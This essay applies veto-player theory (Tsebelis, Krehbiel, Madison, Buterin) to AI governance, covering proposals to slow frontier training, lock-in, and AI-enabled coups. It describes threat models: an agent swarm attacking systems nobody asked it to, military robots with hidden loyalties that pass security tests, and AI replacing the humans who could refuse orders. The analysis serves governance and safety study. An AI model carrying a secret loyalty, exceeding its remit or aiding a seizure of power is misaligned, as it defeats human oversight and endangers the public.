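# Veto Players, Divided Power and the Ability to Change Course During the AI Transition

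## Two signs that a society still has choices

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, meaning the rules that stay in force if nobody takes a new decision. A president who must sign a bill is a veto player, and so is each chamber of the legislature that must pass it. Adding veto players usually makes deliberate change harder. This matters for advanced AI because many people hope humanity will keep a wide choice of futures as the technology arrives. They look for two signs that it still has that choice: power spread among many parties, and an ability to notice and correct mistakes. Adding veto players tends to spread power more widely but weaken the ability to notice and correct mistakes.

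### Who would have to agree to a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. His plan has three steps, and each needs the consent of more parties than the one before. A company can take the first step alone, by letting outside evaluators work inside the firm, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately. In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Part of this is legally difficult and requires government support. In the third, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, and someone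 would have to verify that those governments complied.

Several of the people whose consent mattered gave it quickly, at least in words. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, as Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, according to Parekh's personal newsletter, *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. The obstacles they listed to doing it together were competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump, whose administration did not want to lose the American lead over China.

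In November Anthropic took two steps alone, without needing anyone's permission. It delayed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage of building one, by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make later models more capable. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the same closeness limits what the delay can achieve, since a rival that trains on schedule will still advance the frontier. Such a rival holds an informal veto, meaning that it can stop a slowdown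 by refusing to carry it out, even though it has no legal right to block one.

A federal law would bind the rivals, but both chambers of Congress would have to pass it and the president would ordinarily have to sign it. The White House has used a faster route. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At a meeting in December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The first standards are therefore due about four months after the signing, without a vote in Congress. However, a signatory that changes its mind would be breaking a promise, not violating a statute.

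State governments can pass their own laws without waiting for Congress, though they have no veto over what it does. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can pass stricter ones, while supporters of federal preemption want to stop states from making their own rules. Preemption would take away the states' power to act on their own but leave the number of vetoes in Washington unchanged.

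A company can train a larger model without the agreement of any of these parties, because existing rules already permit it. The number of veto players therefore depends on the change in question. A licensing law that forbade large training runs without a regulator's approval would shift the burden of getting agreement to those who want to move quickly.

The absence of a slowdown also doesn't prove that a veto stopped one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to separate the two claims and say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, the obstacle is the lack of agreement; otherwise, he would not want the pause even if all the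 others agreed to it.

### Optionality and how people judge it

Optionality is the range of futures a society can still choose and reach. A future doesn't count if no group has the means to bring it about, even if it is technically possible, or if almost nobody had a say in it, even if it is likely. Since nobody can count the futures open to a society, observers rely on visible features of the present instead.

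One sign is dispersal of power, the degree to which no single party can decide for everyone. Another is the capacity to correct course, which requires detecting a mistake, agreeing on a remedy and carrying it out in time. A society can fail at any of these three stages. Amodei's plan addresses all three, using embedded evaluators to detect trouble, agreements among companies and governments to settle on a remedy, and a slower pace to allow time to carry it out before the harm occurs.

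Each feature is only a proxy for optionality. Ten governments might share a treaty on AI training, each with a veto over amendments. If all ten think the treaty is obsolete but each wants a different replacement, nothing can change, even though no government dominates the others. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes two ways such a situation could be more durable. Two countries might sign a treaty and build their police and military AI systems to enforce it indefinitely. Or defence might become so much stronger than attack that the balance of power never shifts again. In both cases power would remain divided, but much about the future would be settled.

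The opposite failure is a dictator who can reverse a policy in an afternoon. His regime does very well if we measure only how fast the state can change course, but it corrects only what he considers a mistake. He alone has the power to choose, and everyone else lives with the result.

Even without a dictator, people may disagree about what counts as a mistake. Amodei would consider it a mistake to let capabilities run ahead of safety work, while an administration that fears losing its lead over China may consider a slowdown the mistake. If a government could change direction within a week, one side would see it as correcting mistakes and the other as making new ones, so speed alone is not enough to judge how well a society corrects itself.

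A society might also do well on both counts and still have few futures within reach because it is poor, lacks the science it needs (to cure a disease, for example), or faces a high risk of catastrophe.

### Viatopia and the origin of the two signs

MacAskill's concept of viatopia is a recent version of the idea that a society should be judged by what it can still become rather than by how closely it matches an ideal. A viatopia is a condition from which many good futures remain reachable. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway stage at which society is already heading for something close to the best outcome it could achieve, even if nobody can yet describe that outcome. MacAskill compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

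MacAskill contrasts the concept with two alternatives, utopianism and piecemeal reform. Utopians choose a final state and aim at it. He thinks their record is bad, because each generation was confident about the perfect society and later generations found obvious faults in its design. Piecemeal reformers solve the most urgent problem and then the next. He sees much to like in that approach, but expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, to bring many large problems at once. Reformers would then need a way to rank those problems and to decide whether to speed AI up for its benefits or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

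He offers two lists of features. One contains what he calls societal primary goods, things useful to a society whatever its members want:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition in which everyone loses
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

The other contains conditions that help a society steer:

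- optionality, so that a wide variety of futures stays possible
- people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values
- collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time
- decision procedures that help people achieve what they value
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

MacAskill calls the lists provisional. An earlier, shorter version in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) has four features: very low existential risk, room for many moral points of view, many futures still open, and major decisions made through thoughtful, reflective processes.

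Neither version lists dispersal of power or course correction under those names. Dispersal is closest to a theme in the last essay of *Better Futures*. There, MacAskill includes preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives among the ways to keep options open, along with explicitly temporary commitments and a slower intelligence explosion. Course correction draws on his items about coordination, deliberation and decision procedures, and on the concern with detection and timing in proposals such as Amodei's. The pair therefore combines items from several authors' lists and is not an established index. MacAskill does not pair the two signs, and there is no agreed rate at which a gain in one offsets a loss in the other.

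The conflict between them already appears in his second list. He wants a wide variety of futures to stay possible, and he wants the structures that protect this variety to be hard to overturn. Vetoes are one obvious way to do this, but they would also make the structures' faults harder to fix.

### Lock-in, and why speed raises the stakes

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to leave. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on how AI might cause lock-in, sets the threshold at stability for centuries or longer. MacAskill finds the emphasis on impossibility misleading, because in some of the cases that worry him most, the rulers could change society at any moment but never will. He prefers a probabilistic definition by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty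 about its long-run form before that time, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial chance afterwards. This definition includes rulers who could change society but never will, as well as a contest between the United States and China for lasting dominance, where the winner's institutions might keep changing but the outcome would still have narrowed what could follow. The definition is vague, however, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

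Until now, many arrangements that people could not correct have eventually decayed. Rulers died, and they could not fix their successors' values or build institutions that would faithfully pursue their aims. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, could remove those limits. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. That power could then store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later systems had kept to their purpose.

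He expects such technologies, if they come, to arrive close together, over years or decades, so a highly open future could narrow quite suddenly. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI itself, will start within ten years. These are one philosopher's judgements and are not based on measurement. The enforced constitution also depends on AI that reliably does what its owners intend, which companies cannot yet guarantee. Amodei's case for a slowdown rests partly on a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

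That incident illustrates the danger of leaving a mistake uncorrected. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over much of the internet, and he believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce such risks. Yet he concedes, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that laws take time while AI moves very quickly. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If his dates are even roughly right, a remedy that needs the approval of many actors may come after the damage is done, and each additional veto player looks like a hazard.

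A seizure of power calls for the reverse. Here speed helps whoever moves first, and a body that can block the move may be the only protection. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which short periods of entrenchment lead to longer ones. A government that secured its power for five years might use that time to acquire surveillance and weapons that secured it for fifty. He thinks periods of reflection could extend themselves in a similar way, so the process doesn't necessarily favour tyrants, but it does shorten the time others have to undo a seizure. An office with authority to halt all frontier training within a day would be valuable against a runaway system, but it would also be a target for anyone trying to seize power.

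People who accept both dangers still disagree about how consent should work. Some would require many parties to agree, chiefly because concentrated power may be impossible to undo. Others want fewer vetoes and a stronger ability to steer, since a society that cannot act will get whatever outcome competition produces. Sceptics of the whole framing hold that the number of vetoes matters little by itself. Still others would set different consent rules for different decisions, so that stopping something dangerous might need fewer approvals than making a permanent commitment. The disagreement comes down to whether deadlock keeps options open while AI advances and whether divided governments can correct course fast enough.

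## How each added veto narrows the changes that can pass

Both questions depend on how much change a given set of vetoes rules out, and political scientists have a standard way to work this out. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, George Tsebelis (1995) compared countries by their capacity to change policy. He argued that the usual labels, such as presidential or parliamentary and two-party or multiparty, are a poor guide to it. His later book, *Veto Players* (2002), groups Italy with the United States because in both countries several actors must agree before a law can change, even though the two have different types of government and different party systems. In Britain and Greece, normally only the governing party has to agree.

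### Institutional and partisan veto players

Institutional veto players, such as the US president and the two chambers of Congress, get their power from a constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition, and each normally has to approve a bill before the government introduces it. No constitution gives these parties a veto, and the larger partners sometimes have enough votes to pass a bill without the smallest. But a party that loses on something it cares about can leave the government, and the others would then have to form a new one. Tsebelis quotes a leader of Denmark's liberal party on what this meant in practice: "We could stop everything we did not like."

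Some bodies that look powerful have no veto. The British House of Lords can delay a bill, but the Commons can ultimately overrule it, so Tsebelis counts Britain as having a single chamber. Courts, armies and interest groups can sometimes block a policy. Tsebelis leaves most of them out when he compares many countries, but he advises anyone studying a single case to find them all. Deciding which ones count is itself a problem.

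### The winset on a line from 0 to 100

Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it decided alone. In the simplest version of the model, a player prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point. The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo.

Suppose a line measures how strictly a law limits AI training, from no limit at 0 to a complete ban at 100. The law now stands at 30, and three players with ideal points at 50, 60 and 80 must agree to change it. The player at 50 accepts any law closer to 50 than the current one, which means anything between 30 and 70. The player at 60 accepts anything from 30 up to 90, and the player at 80 accepts anything from 30 to the end of the line. All three accept anything between 30 and 70, and that range is the winset. When all the players want to move in the same direction, the one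 closest to the status quo sets the limit. If that player's ideal point is p and the status quo is s, the limit is 2p − s.

The effect of a fourth player depends on where it stands:

- At 35, it accepts nothing beyond 40, so the winset shrinks to 30–40.
- At 20, it wants a looser law and accepts only 10–30. The other three accept only a stricter one, so no change can pass.
- At 65, it accepts anything up to 100, and the winset stays at 30–70.

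A new veto can never widen the range, because any proposal that satisfies four players also satisfies the original three.

The player at 65 changes nothing because it lies between existing players, which Tsebelis calls the absorption rule. If the players at 50 and 80 both prefer a proposal to the status quo, both are on the proposal's side of the halfway point between the two policies, and so is anyone between them. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis proves that the rule also holds for any number of issues at once.

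A player at 90 would also leave the winset at 30–70, but only because of where the law stands now, whereas an absorbed player makes no difference wherever the law stands. If the law stood at 85, the original three would all accept a cut to anywhere above 75, and the player at 90 would block it.

In France, for example, a right-wing majority governing alongside the Socialist president François Mitterrand tried to pass measures as government ordinances, which he refused to sign. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which the president could not veto. A president from the majority's own camp would have had the same power over ordinances, but it would not have limited what the majority could pass.

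### Where policy gets stuck

The core is the set of policies that the players cannot replace, because each alternative would draw an objection from at least one of them. When policies lie on a line and every player has a veto, the core runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest. With players at 50, 60 and 80, the core is 50–80. If the law is anywhere in that range, the player at 50 objects to making it stricter and the player at 80 objects to making it looser.

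A fourth player at 35 extends the core to 35–80, and one at 20 extends it to 20–80. In the second case the current law, at 30, falls inside the core, so nothing can pass. Unlike the winset, which depends on where the law stands today, the core includes every position from which no change could pass.

Tsebelis works mainly with the winset because a core often doesn't exist when legislators vote by majority on several issues at once. For almost any policy, some majority would prefer a different one. The winset still exists, and its size is a reasonable measure of how easily policy can change. A large winset contains more proposals that could succeed, including more that also meet outside constraints. A small one allows only small changes, and if passing a law takes effort, legislators may not bother with a slight improvement.

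The number of players is the first of three things that affect which changes can pass. The second is the distance between them. With two players at 50 and 80 and the law still at 30, the limit on change is 70. If the first player moves to 40, further from the second, the limit falls to 50. If the second moves from 80 to 95 instead, the winset stays the same but the core grows from 50–80 to 50–95. Before that move, both players would have agreed to relax a law at 90, but now the second would refuse.

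The third is the internal cohesion of each player. A divided chamber or party that decides by simple majority can accept somewhat more changes than a united one, because several different majorities are possible when its members vote on two or more issues. Tsebelis measures this extra room with the yolk, a usually small circle near the middle of the members' ideal points. If the status quo lies at a distance d from the yolk's centre and the yolk's radius is r, every policy that some majority prefers to the status quo lies within d + 2r of the centre. With a distance of 20 and a radius of 3, a majority might accept policies up to 26 points from the centre, while a single person whose ideal point is the centre would accept only those less than 20 away.

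A supermajority rule reverses this effect. If a chamber needs two-thirds of its votes, the deciding member is some way from the centre, and moves further away as the members become more scattered. Tsebelis points out that a simple majority rule can turn into a supermajority rule when members are absent. If a rule requires a majority of all members, three-quarters of those present must agree when a third are absent, and all of them must agree when half are absent.

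### The agenda setter's advantage

Which proposal in the winset passes depends largely on the agenda setter, the player who chooses the proposal that the others must accept or reject. With players at 50, 60 and 80 and a winset of 30–70, the players at 50 and 60 would each propose their own position. The player at 80 would propose something just under 70, the strictest law that the player at 50 will accept. The choice of agenda setter can therefore move the result by almost 20 points.

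If a fourth player at 35 joins, the winset is only 30–40. The newcomer would propose 35 and any of the others would propose just under 40, so the choice of proposer changes the outcome by less than 5 points. With a player at 20, the choice makes no difference. Tsebelis concludes more generally that agenda-setting power shrinks as policy becomes harder to change. Adding vetoes thus reduces what the proposer can achieve, as well as what all the players can achieve together.

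The power to block is worth much less than the power to propose. Tsebelis traces this observation to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that people came to despise tribunes who could veto measures but had no share in executive power. According to Tsebelis, the legislature usually has the advantage in lawmaking in modern presidential systems, because it writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. When the Clinton administration sent Congress its draft health plan, committees considered so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed.

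How much a veto protects its holder also depends on the current law, and the protection is strongest when the holder already likes that law. *Veto Games* (Miller 2000) analyses a Congress that writes bills and a president who can veto them. To illustrate the result, suppose the president's ideal point is 40, the median member of Congress's is 60, and Congress cannot override a veto. If the law is at 10, the president will accept anything up to 70, so Congress gets the 60 it wants. If the law is at 30, Congress can get just under 50, and if the law is at 38, just under 42.

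Miller also shows that both sides can lose if Congress fails to look ahead. If the law is at 30 and Congress insists on 60, it will provoke a veto and the law will stay at 30, although both sides would have preferred 45.

### Pivotal votes and the gridlock interval

Tsebelis's basic model treats a whole chamber as one player. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics* (1998), looked inside the US Congress for the individual members whose votes decide whether a bill survives. He wanted to explain gridlock, a persistent inability to pass major laws even when majorities in Congress or the president seem to prefer them to the status quo. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a 2020 lecture course at MIT, sets out the model in four moves:

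1. The median member of the legislature, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or leaves the law alone.
2. Opponents may filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Stopping them takes three-fifths of the votes.
3. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.
4. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes.

At the second and fourth moves, one member is pivotal because that member's vote completes the required supermajority. In a simple example, members are spread evenly from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and the president is at 80. Moving a law to the right requires the support of everyone from 40 upwards, so the member at 40 can block the change by joining a filibuster. Moving a law to the left requires overriding the president's veto, which takes everyone up to about 67, so the member at 67 can block the change by refusing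 to override. A law anywhere between 40 and 67 therefore cannot move in either direction, and Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval.

Laws outside the interval can change, and the more extreme they are, the further they can move. The member at 40 would let a law at 30 move to 50, but a law at 36 only to just under 44. Policy in this model tends to stay still for long periods and then change a lot at once. Winning coalitions are also usually larger than a bare majority and include members of both parties, because a bare majority isn't enough to end a filibuster.

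Now suppose the president agrees with the median member at 50. The veto no longer protects laws on the right, but a filibuster still does, since moving a law to the left takes the votes of everyone up to 60. The gridlock interval shrinks from 40–67 to 40–60, about three-quarters of its former width. This is why Krehbiel claims that divided government, in which different parties hold Congress and the presidency, has little effect on how much legislation passes. Gridlock is common even when one party holds both.

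A change of president still allows some stuck laws to change. In the example, a law at 65 was stuck under the first president but can move to just over 55 under the second. Family leave in the early 1990s seems to fit this pattern. Magazinnik uses it as a case of gridlock in which the president and the member whose vote was needed to override a veto were both to the right of existing law. Tsebelis listed family leave among the areas where the Clinton administration, elected in 1992, could move quickly.

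The interval can widen without any new veto, so counting formal vetoes is not enough to measure it. Miller observes that the distance between the two members who could block an override, one on each side, depends on the size of the required majority and how widely members' views are spread. The same is true of the filibuster. If 45 members stand at 20, 45 at 80 and 10 at 50, no proposal can win 60 votes without support from both camps. Every law between 20 and 80 is then stuck, under the same rules that left only 40–60 or 40–67 stuck before.

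Krehbiel's model is deliberately simple. It places policies on a single left-right line and leaves out political parties, interest groups and the local favours that leaders can trade for votes. It also assumes that members can amend bills freely. Some rival theories hold that the majority party controls which bills reach a vote. If so, that party has an agenda setter's advantage that the model omits.

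### Vetoes as a filter for mistakes

The players in these models know what they want. People also value vetoes because an extra reviewer may catch a decision-maker's mistake. Simple arithmetic with invented probabilities illustrates how well this can work.

Suppose each player independently approves a harmful change with probability 0.3 and a useful one with probability 0.9. With n players, a harmful change passes with probability 0.3ⁿ and a useful one with probability 0.9ⁿ. If each player approves a useful change with probability only 0.6, it passes with probability 0.6ⁿ.

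| Players who must agree | Harmful change passes | Useful change passes | Useful change with weaker support passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 9% | 81% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 73% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 66% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 59% | 8% |

With one player, a useful change is three times as likely to pass as a harmful one, and with five it is 243 times as likely. Five players let a harmful change through only about once in 400 attempts, but they also block 41% of useful changes, compared with 10% for one player.

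Most of the protection comes from the first few vetoes. Out of 100 harmful and 100 useful proposals, the second player stops another 21 harmful ones but also blocks 9 useful ones. The third stops about 6 more harmful ones but blocks another 8 useful ones. If both kinds of proposal are equally common, the best number of players is two when a harmful change does as much damage as a useful one does good, four when it does ten times as much, and six when it does a hundred times as much.

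These figures are sensitive to how easily players recognise a useful change. Players may underrate one because its benefits are uncertain or because it would leave some of them worse off. If each player approves a useful change with probability 0.6, only about 8% of useful changes get past five vetoes, and even the second veto blocks more useful proposals than harmful ones, 24 against 21.

Extra vetoes block fewer harmful changes when the players' judgements are correlated. If five players always reach the same verdict, they are no better than one, and the harmful change passes 30% of the time and the useful one 90%. Suppose instead that they share a verdict one time in five, perhaps because they all rely on the same company's safety report, and otherwise judge independently. The harmful change then passes 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 0.24% of the time, or about 6.2%. That is roughly 25 times as often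 as with full independence, while the useful change's chance of passing rises only from 59% to 65%. If they share a verdict half the time, the harmful change passes 15% of the time and the useful one 75%.

James Madison made a similar point about legislatures in *Federalist* No. 62, which Tsebelis quotes. He thought that the more two chambers differed, the less likely they were to join in "sinister combinations". However, chambers that answer to different voters tend to have different goals as well as make different mistakes. The differences that help them catch each other's errors can also put their ideal points further apart, which shrinks the winset. Ideally, players would share goals but rely on separate evidence, but constitutions have no obvious way to guarantee that.

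The vetoes also apply only to changes that need approval. They cannot stop a harmful training run that existing rules already permit, but a new rule against such runs would need approval from all five players.

### How much policy can change, and in which direction

Tsebelis calls himself agnostic about whether stability is good. Whether people want a system that can change the status quo quickly will depend on whether they like the status quo. He gives pre-revolutionary France and apartheid South Africa as cases where the ability to change was desirable, and established civil rights as a case where stability is. In his 2000 paper he calls the point almost trivial but says that people ignore it surprisingly often.

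His theory therefore predicts how far policy can move from where it is, but not whether the move will be an improvement. He expects governments with many veto players to keep their existing habits, so that Italy goes on running high deficits and Switzerland low ones. This differs from the claim that such governments run large deficits because each player demands its share of the budget. To predict the direction of change, a researcher also needs to know what the players want, where the status quo lies and who sets the agenda.

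Many veto players with widely differing preferences will keep policy stable, but having only one veto player doesn't guarantee change. A government that can rewrite a law in a week might leave it alone for decades because it likes the law.

The theory also sets aside bargains across issues. In the first example, a player at 20 blocked every stricter limit on training, but the others might win its consent by giving it something it wants on taxes or trade. Real negotiators may therefore escape some deadlocks that look complete on the line. Tsebelis acknowledges that such deals happen, but he excludes them because they would make almost any outcome possible and the theory could then predict very little.

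The effects of a law can change while the law stays the same. This can happen because circumstances change, which political scientists call drift, or because courts and agencies change what the law means in practice. With players at 50, 60 and 80, suppose a court interprets the law as requiring 75. The player at 80 will oppose any new law that sets a lower figure, and the player at 50 will oppose any that sets a higher one, so the court's reading stands. A fourth player at 20 would widen the range of readings that the players cannot overturn from 50–80 to 20–80.

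Tsebelis uses this reasoning to explain why the US Supreme Court could make some of the largest political changes since the Second World War, including its decisions on school desegregation and reproductive rights. He expects the same conditions to give bureaucrats more freedom in interpreting the law. More vetoes over legislation can therefore leave more decisions to judges and officials whom legislators are too divided to overrule.

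## The case for requiring many parties to agree

People who want many parties to have to agree usually accept that some good laws will fail as a result. They think this is worth it because a society can pass a good law a year late but may never recover from a seizure of power. The screening arithmetic supports them on this point, since the best number of vetoes rose from two to six when the damage from a harmful change was a hundred times the benefit of a useful one. Their oldest argument concerns the motives of people in office. A newer one is that AI could take the power to refuse away from people who have never held office.

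### Ambition against ambition

*The Federalist 51* (1788), probably written by James Madison, is about how to stop the branches of a government from taking over one another's powers. Madison thought written limits were not enough. Officials in each branch also needed the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who defends the Senate's powers also defends his own importance, so the arrangement can work even if he cares little about the constitution.

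Madison's officials need less wisdom than reviewers who filter out mistakes, because it is easier to notice that someone is taking your power than to recognise a bad proposal. But they need more independence, so he wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and to depend on the other branches as little as possible for their pay. If the legislature controlled judges' salaries, he argued, the judges would be independent in name only. He allowed an exception for judicial appointments, partly because judges need special qualifications and partly because people with permanent posts soon stop feeling indebted to whoever appointed them.

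By that standard, the auditors in the White House accord on superintelligence are a weak check. The companies that signed the accord agreed to hire the auditors, so each auditor would depend on the company it examines for its fees.

Madison did not want every check to be an absolute veto. He feared that presidents would lack the firmness to use one on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones, even though it looked like their natural defence. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two chambers with different methods of election. The federal system added what he called a "double security" by dividing power between the states and the national government before dividing it again among the branches of each.

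He also worried that a majority with a common interest would oppress everyone else. He rejected the remedy of an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler, because it might side with the majority or turn against both the majority and the minority. He preferred a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form, and a large republic would have more of them than a small one. He predicted that if Rhode Island left the union, its majorities would behave so badly that the factions themselves would soon call for an independent ruler. Having many interests protects people without giving any group a veto, because anyone who wants a majority has to win over many groups that want different things.

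### Rules that people can rely on

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a more recent defence of vetoes in a 2021 essay on what he called the bulldozer versus vetocracy axis. At the bulldozer end, one actor can do something important and disruptive without asking permission. At the vetocracy end, so many parties can block action that little gets done. This axis is distinct from the one between left and right. A city government that clears a neighbourhood to build a motorway acts as a bulldozer, and so does an entrepreneur whose product upends an industry.

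Buterin thinks the physical world has too many vetoes and the digital world too few. He advises protecting only a small number of key institutions very strongly and leaving more room for bulldozers elsewhere. On a blockchain, for example, the shared rules at the base should be very hard to change, while the applications that people build on them can change more freely.

Buterin's main reason is that people need some things they can depend on. If the founders of a blockchain could rewrite its base rules in an afternoon, they could also take the money from a contract meant to pay out savings in 30 years, and careful savers would stay away. A rule that nobody can easily change lets people make plans that would otherwise be too risky, so vetoes at one level can widen the choices available at another. Buterin also thinks the two ends of the axis suit different moments, because a lasting change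 needs a bulldozer to bring it about and vetoes to protect it afterwards.

This reasoning is strongest for rules that people plan around for decades and whose purpose stays the same, such as term limits, regular elections and ownership. It is weaker for a technical limit on AI training, because a threshold that made sense for one generation of chips may be useless for the next, and strong protection against change would keep it in place.

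### The power to refuse an order

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of groups that have no seat in a legislature, and each of these groups has an informal veto because it can refuse. A general who plans a coup, for example, needs soldiers to follow him, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the electricity on.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove these informal vetoes, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

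- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them, and would then no longer need human support.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use their advantage in weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power until a coup was possible.

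A calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection the first of these could remove. Suppose a coup needs ten military units, each of which would refuse with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of the units, only three can refuse, and the chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%. If they replace all ten, it is 100%, even though no law has changed and every formal veto player still holds office.

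Once AI replaces soldiers and officials, formal vetoes have to provide the check on power that those people used to provide. But a leader can ignore a court's ruling or a legislature's vote if everyone who would enforce it answers to that leader. Vetoes therefore protect most if they apply while humans still do the work, to decisions such as who may deploy AI in the army, whose orders it will follow and who may change its instructions.

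Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable systems with several stakeholders. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. An AI that refused to help with a coup would replace some of the lost informal vetoes, and independent suppliers would make it less likely that one hidden flaw affected every system at once. An approval vote would not protect against a secret loyalty that the auditors had missed.

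MacAskill applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he argues that human labour would become worthless soon after AGI, and that whoever could spend the most on computing power would have greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. Workers could then no longer threaten anyone by striking. Shareholders might still have an income, but their dividends wouldn't give them the power to stop anything.

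Vetoes inside a democracy also do nothing about existing autocracies. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives three approaches to the problem, and preventing democracies from turning autocratic is only one of them.

### Whose moral views get a hearing

MacAskill makes two further arguments against concentrated power. The first is that a small group of rulers is less likely to include anyone with the best moral views.

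It depends on how he expects a very good future to come about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, considers two routes. In the first, people widely come to share an accurate moral view and act on it. In the second, which the essay considers more likely, only some people do, or they are only partly motivated to do good, so they have to trade and compromise with everyone else. This second route works only if people with good views have something to bargain with.

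If 1% of people held the best moral view and rulers were a random sample of the population, a single ruler would have a 1% chance of holding it. A group of ten would have about a 10% chance of including someone who did, and a group of a hundred about a 63% chance. Real rulers are not a random sample, and in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become global dictators are also more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Moral progress has also often depended on open debate, and a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might have good views and act on them, but he thinks it improbable, and if the dictator's views were bad, nobody else would have the power to bargain for something better.

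Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives another reason to spread power widely. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Most people may care about it a little but more about themselves.

In a society of 1,000 people, for example, each person might get a benefit of 1 from a dollar spent on themselves and 0.01 from every dollar that anyone spends on ending factory farming. Nobody would give alone, because they would give up 1 to gain 0.01. But if all 1,000 agreed to give a dollar, each would give up 1 and gain 10. If only 50 people held all the wealth and each gave a dollar, each would gain just 0.5, so they would keep their money. A single ruler would gain only 0.01 from each dollar given and would also keep the money. People's values are the same in all three cases, but only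 the society with widely spread wealth pays to end factory farming.

The essay draws this conclusion tentatively and says that people would also need to get better at coordinating. In the example, any one person would do even better by letting the other 999 pay. If the agreement needed everyone's consent, each person could hold out for a special deal. The argument therefore supports spreading wealth and influence more than it supports giving everyone a veto.

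### Why a ruling group might never leave

MacAskill's second argument is that AI could let a ruling group persist indefinitely. The AGI that enforces a constitution is one way to do this, but he describes others that would work without a written one.

Death has so far limited how long any one person could rule. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference the regime could have lasted forever. The copies would also have removed the informal vetoes, since everyone in the chain of command would have shared his aims.

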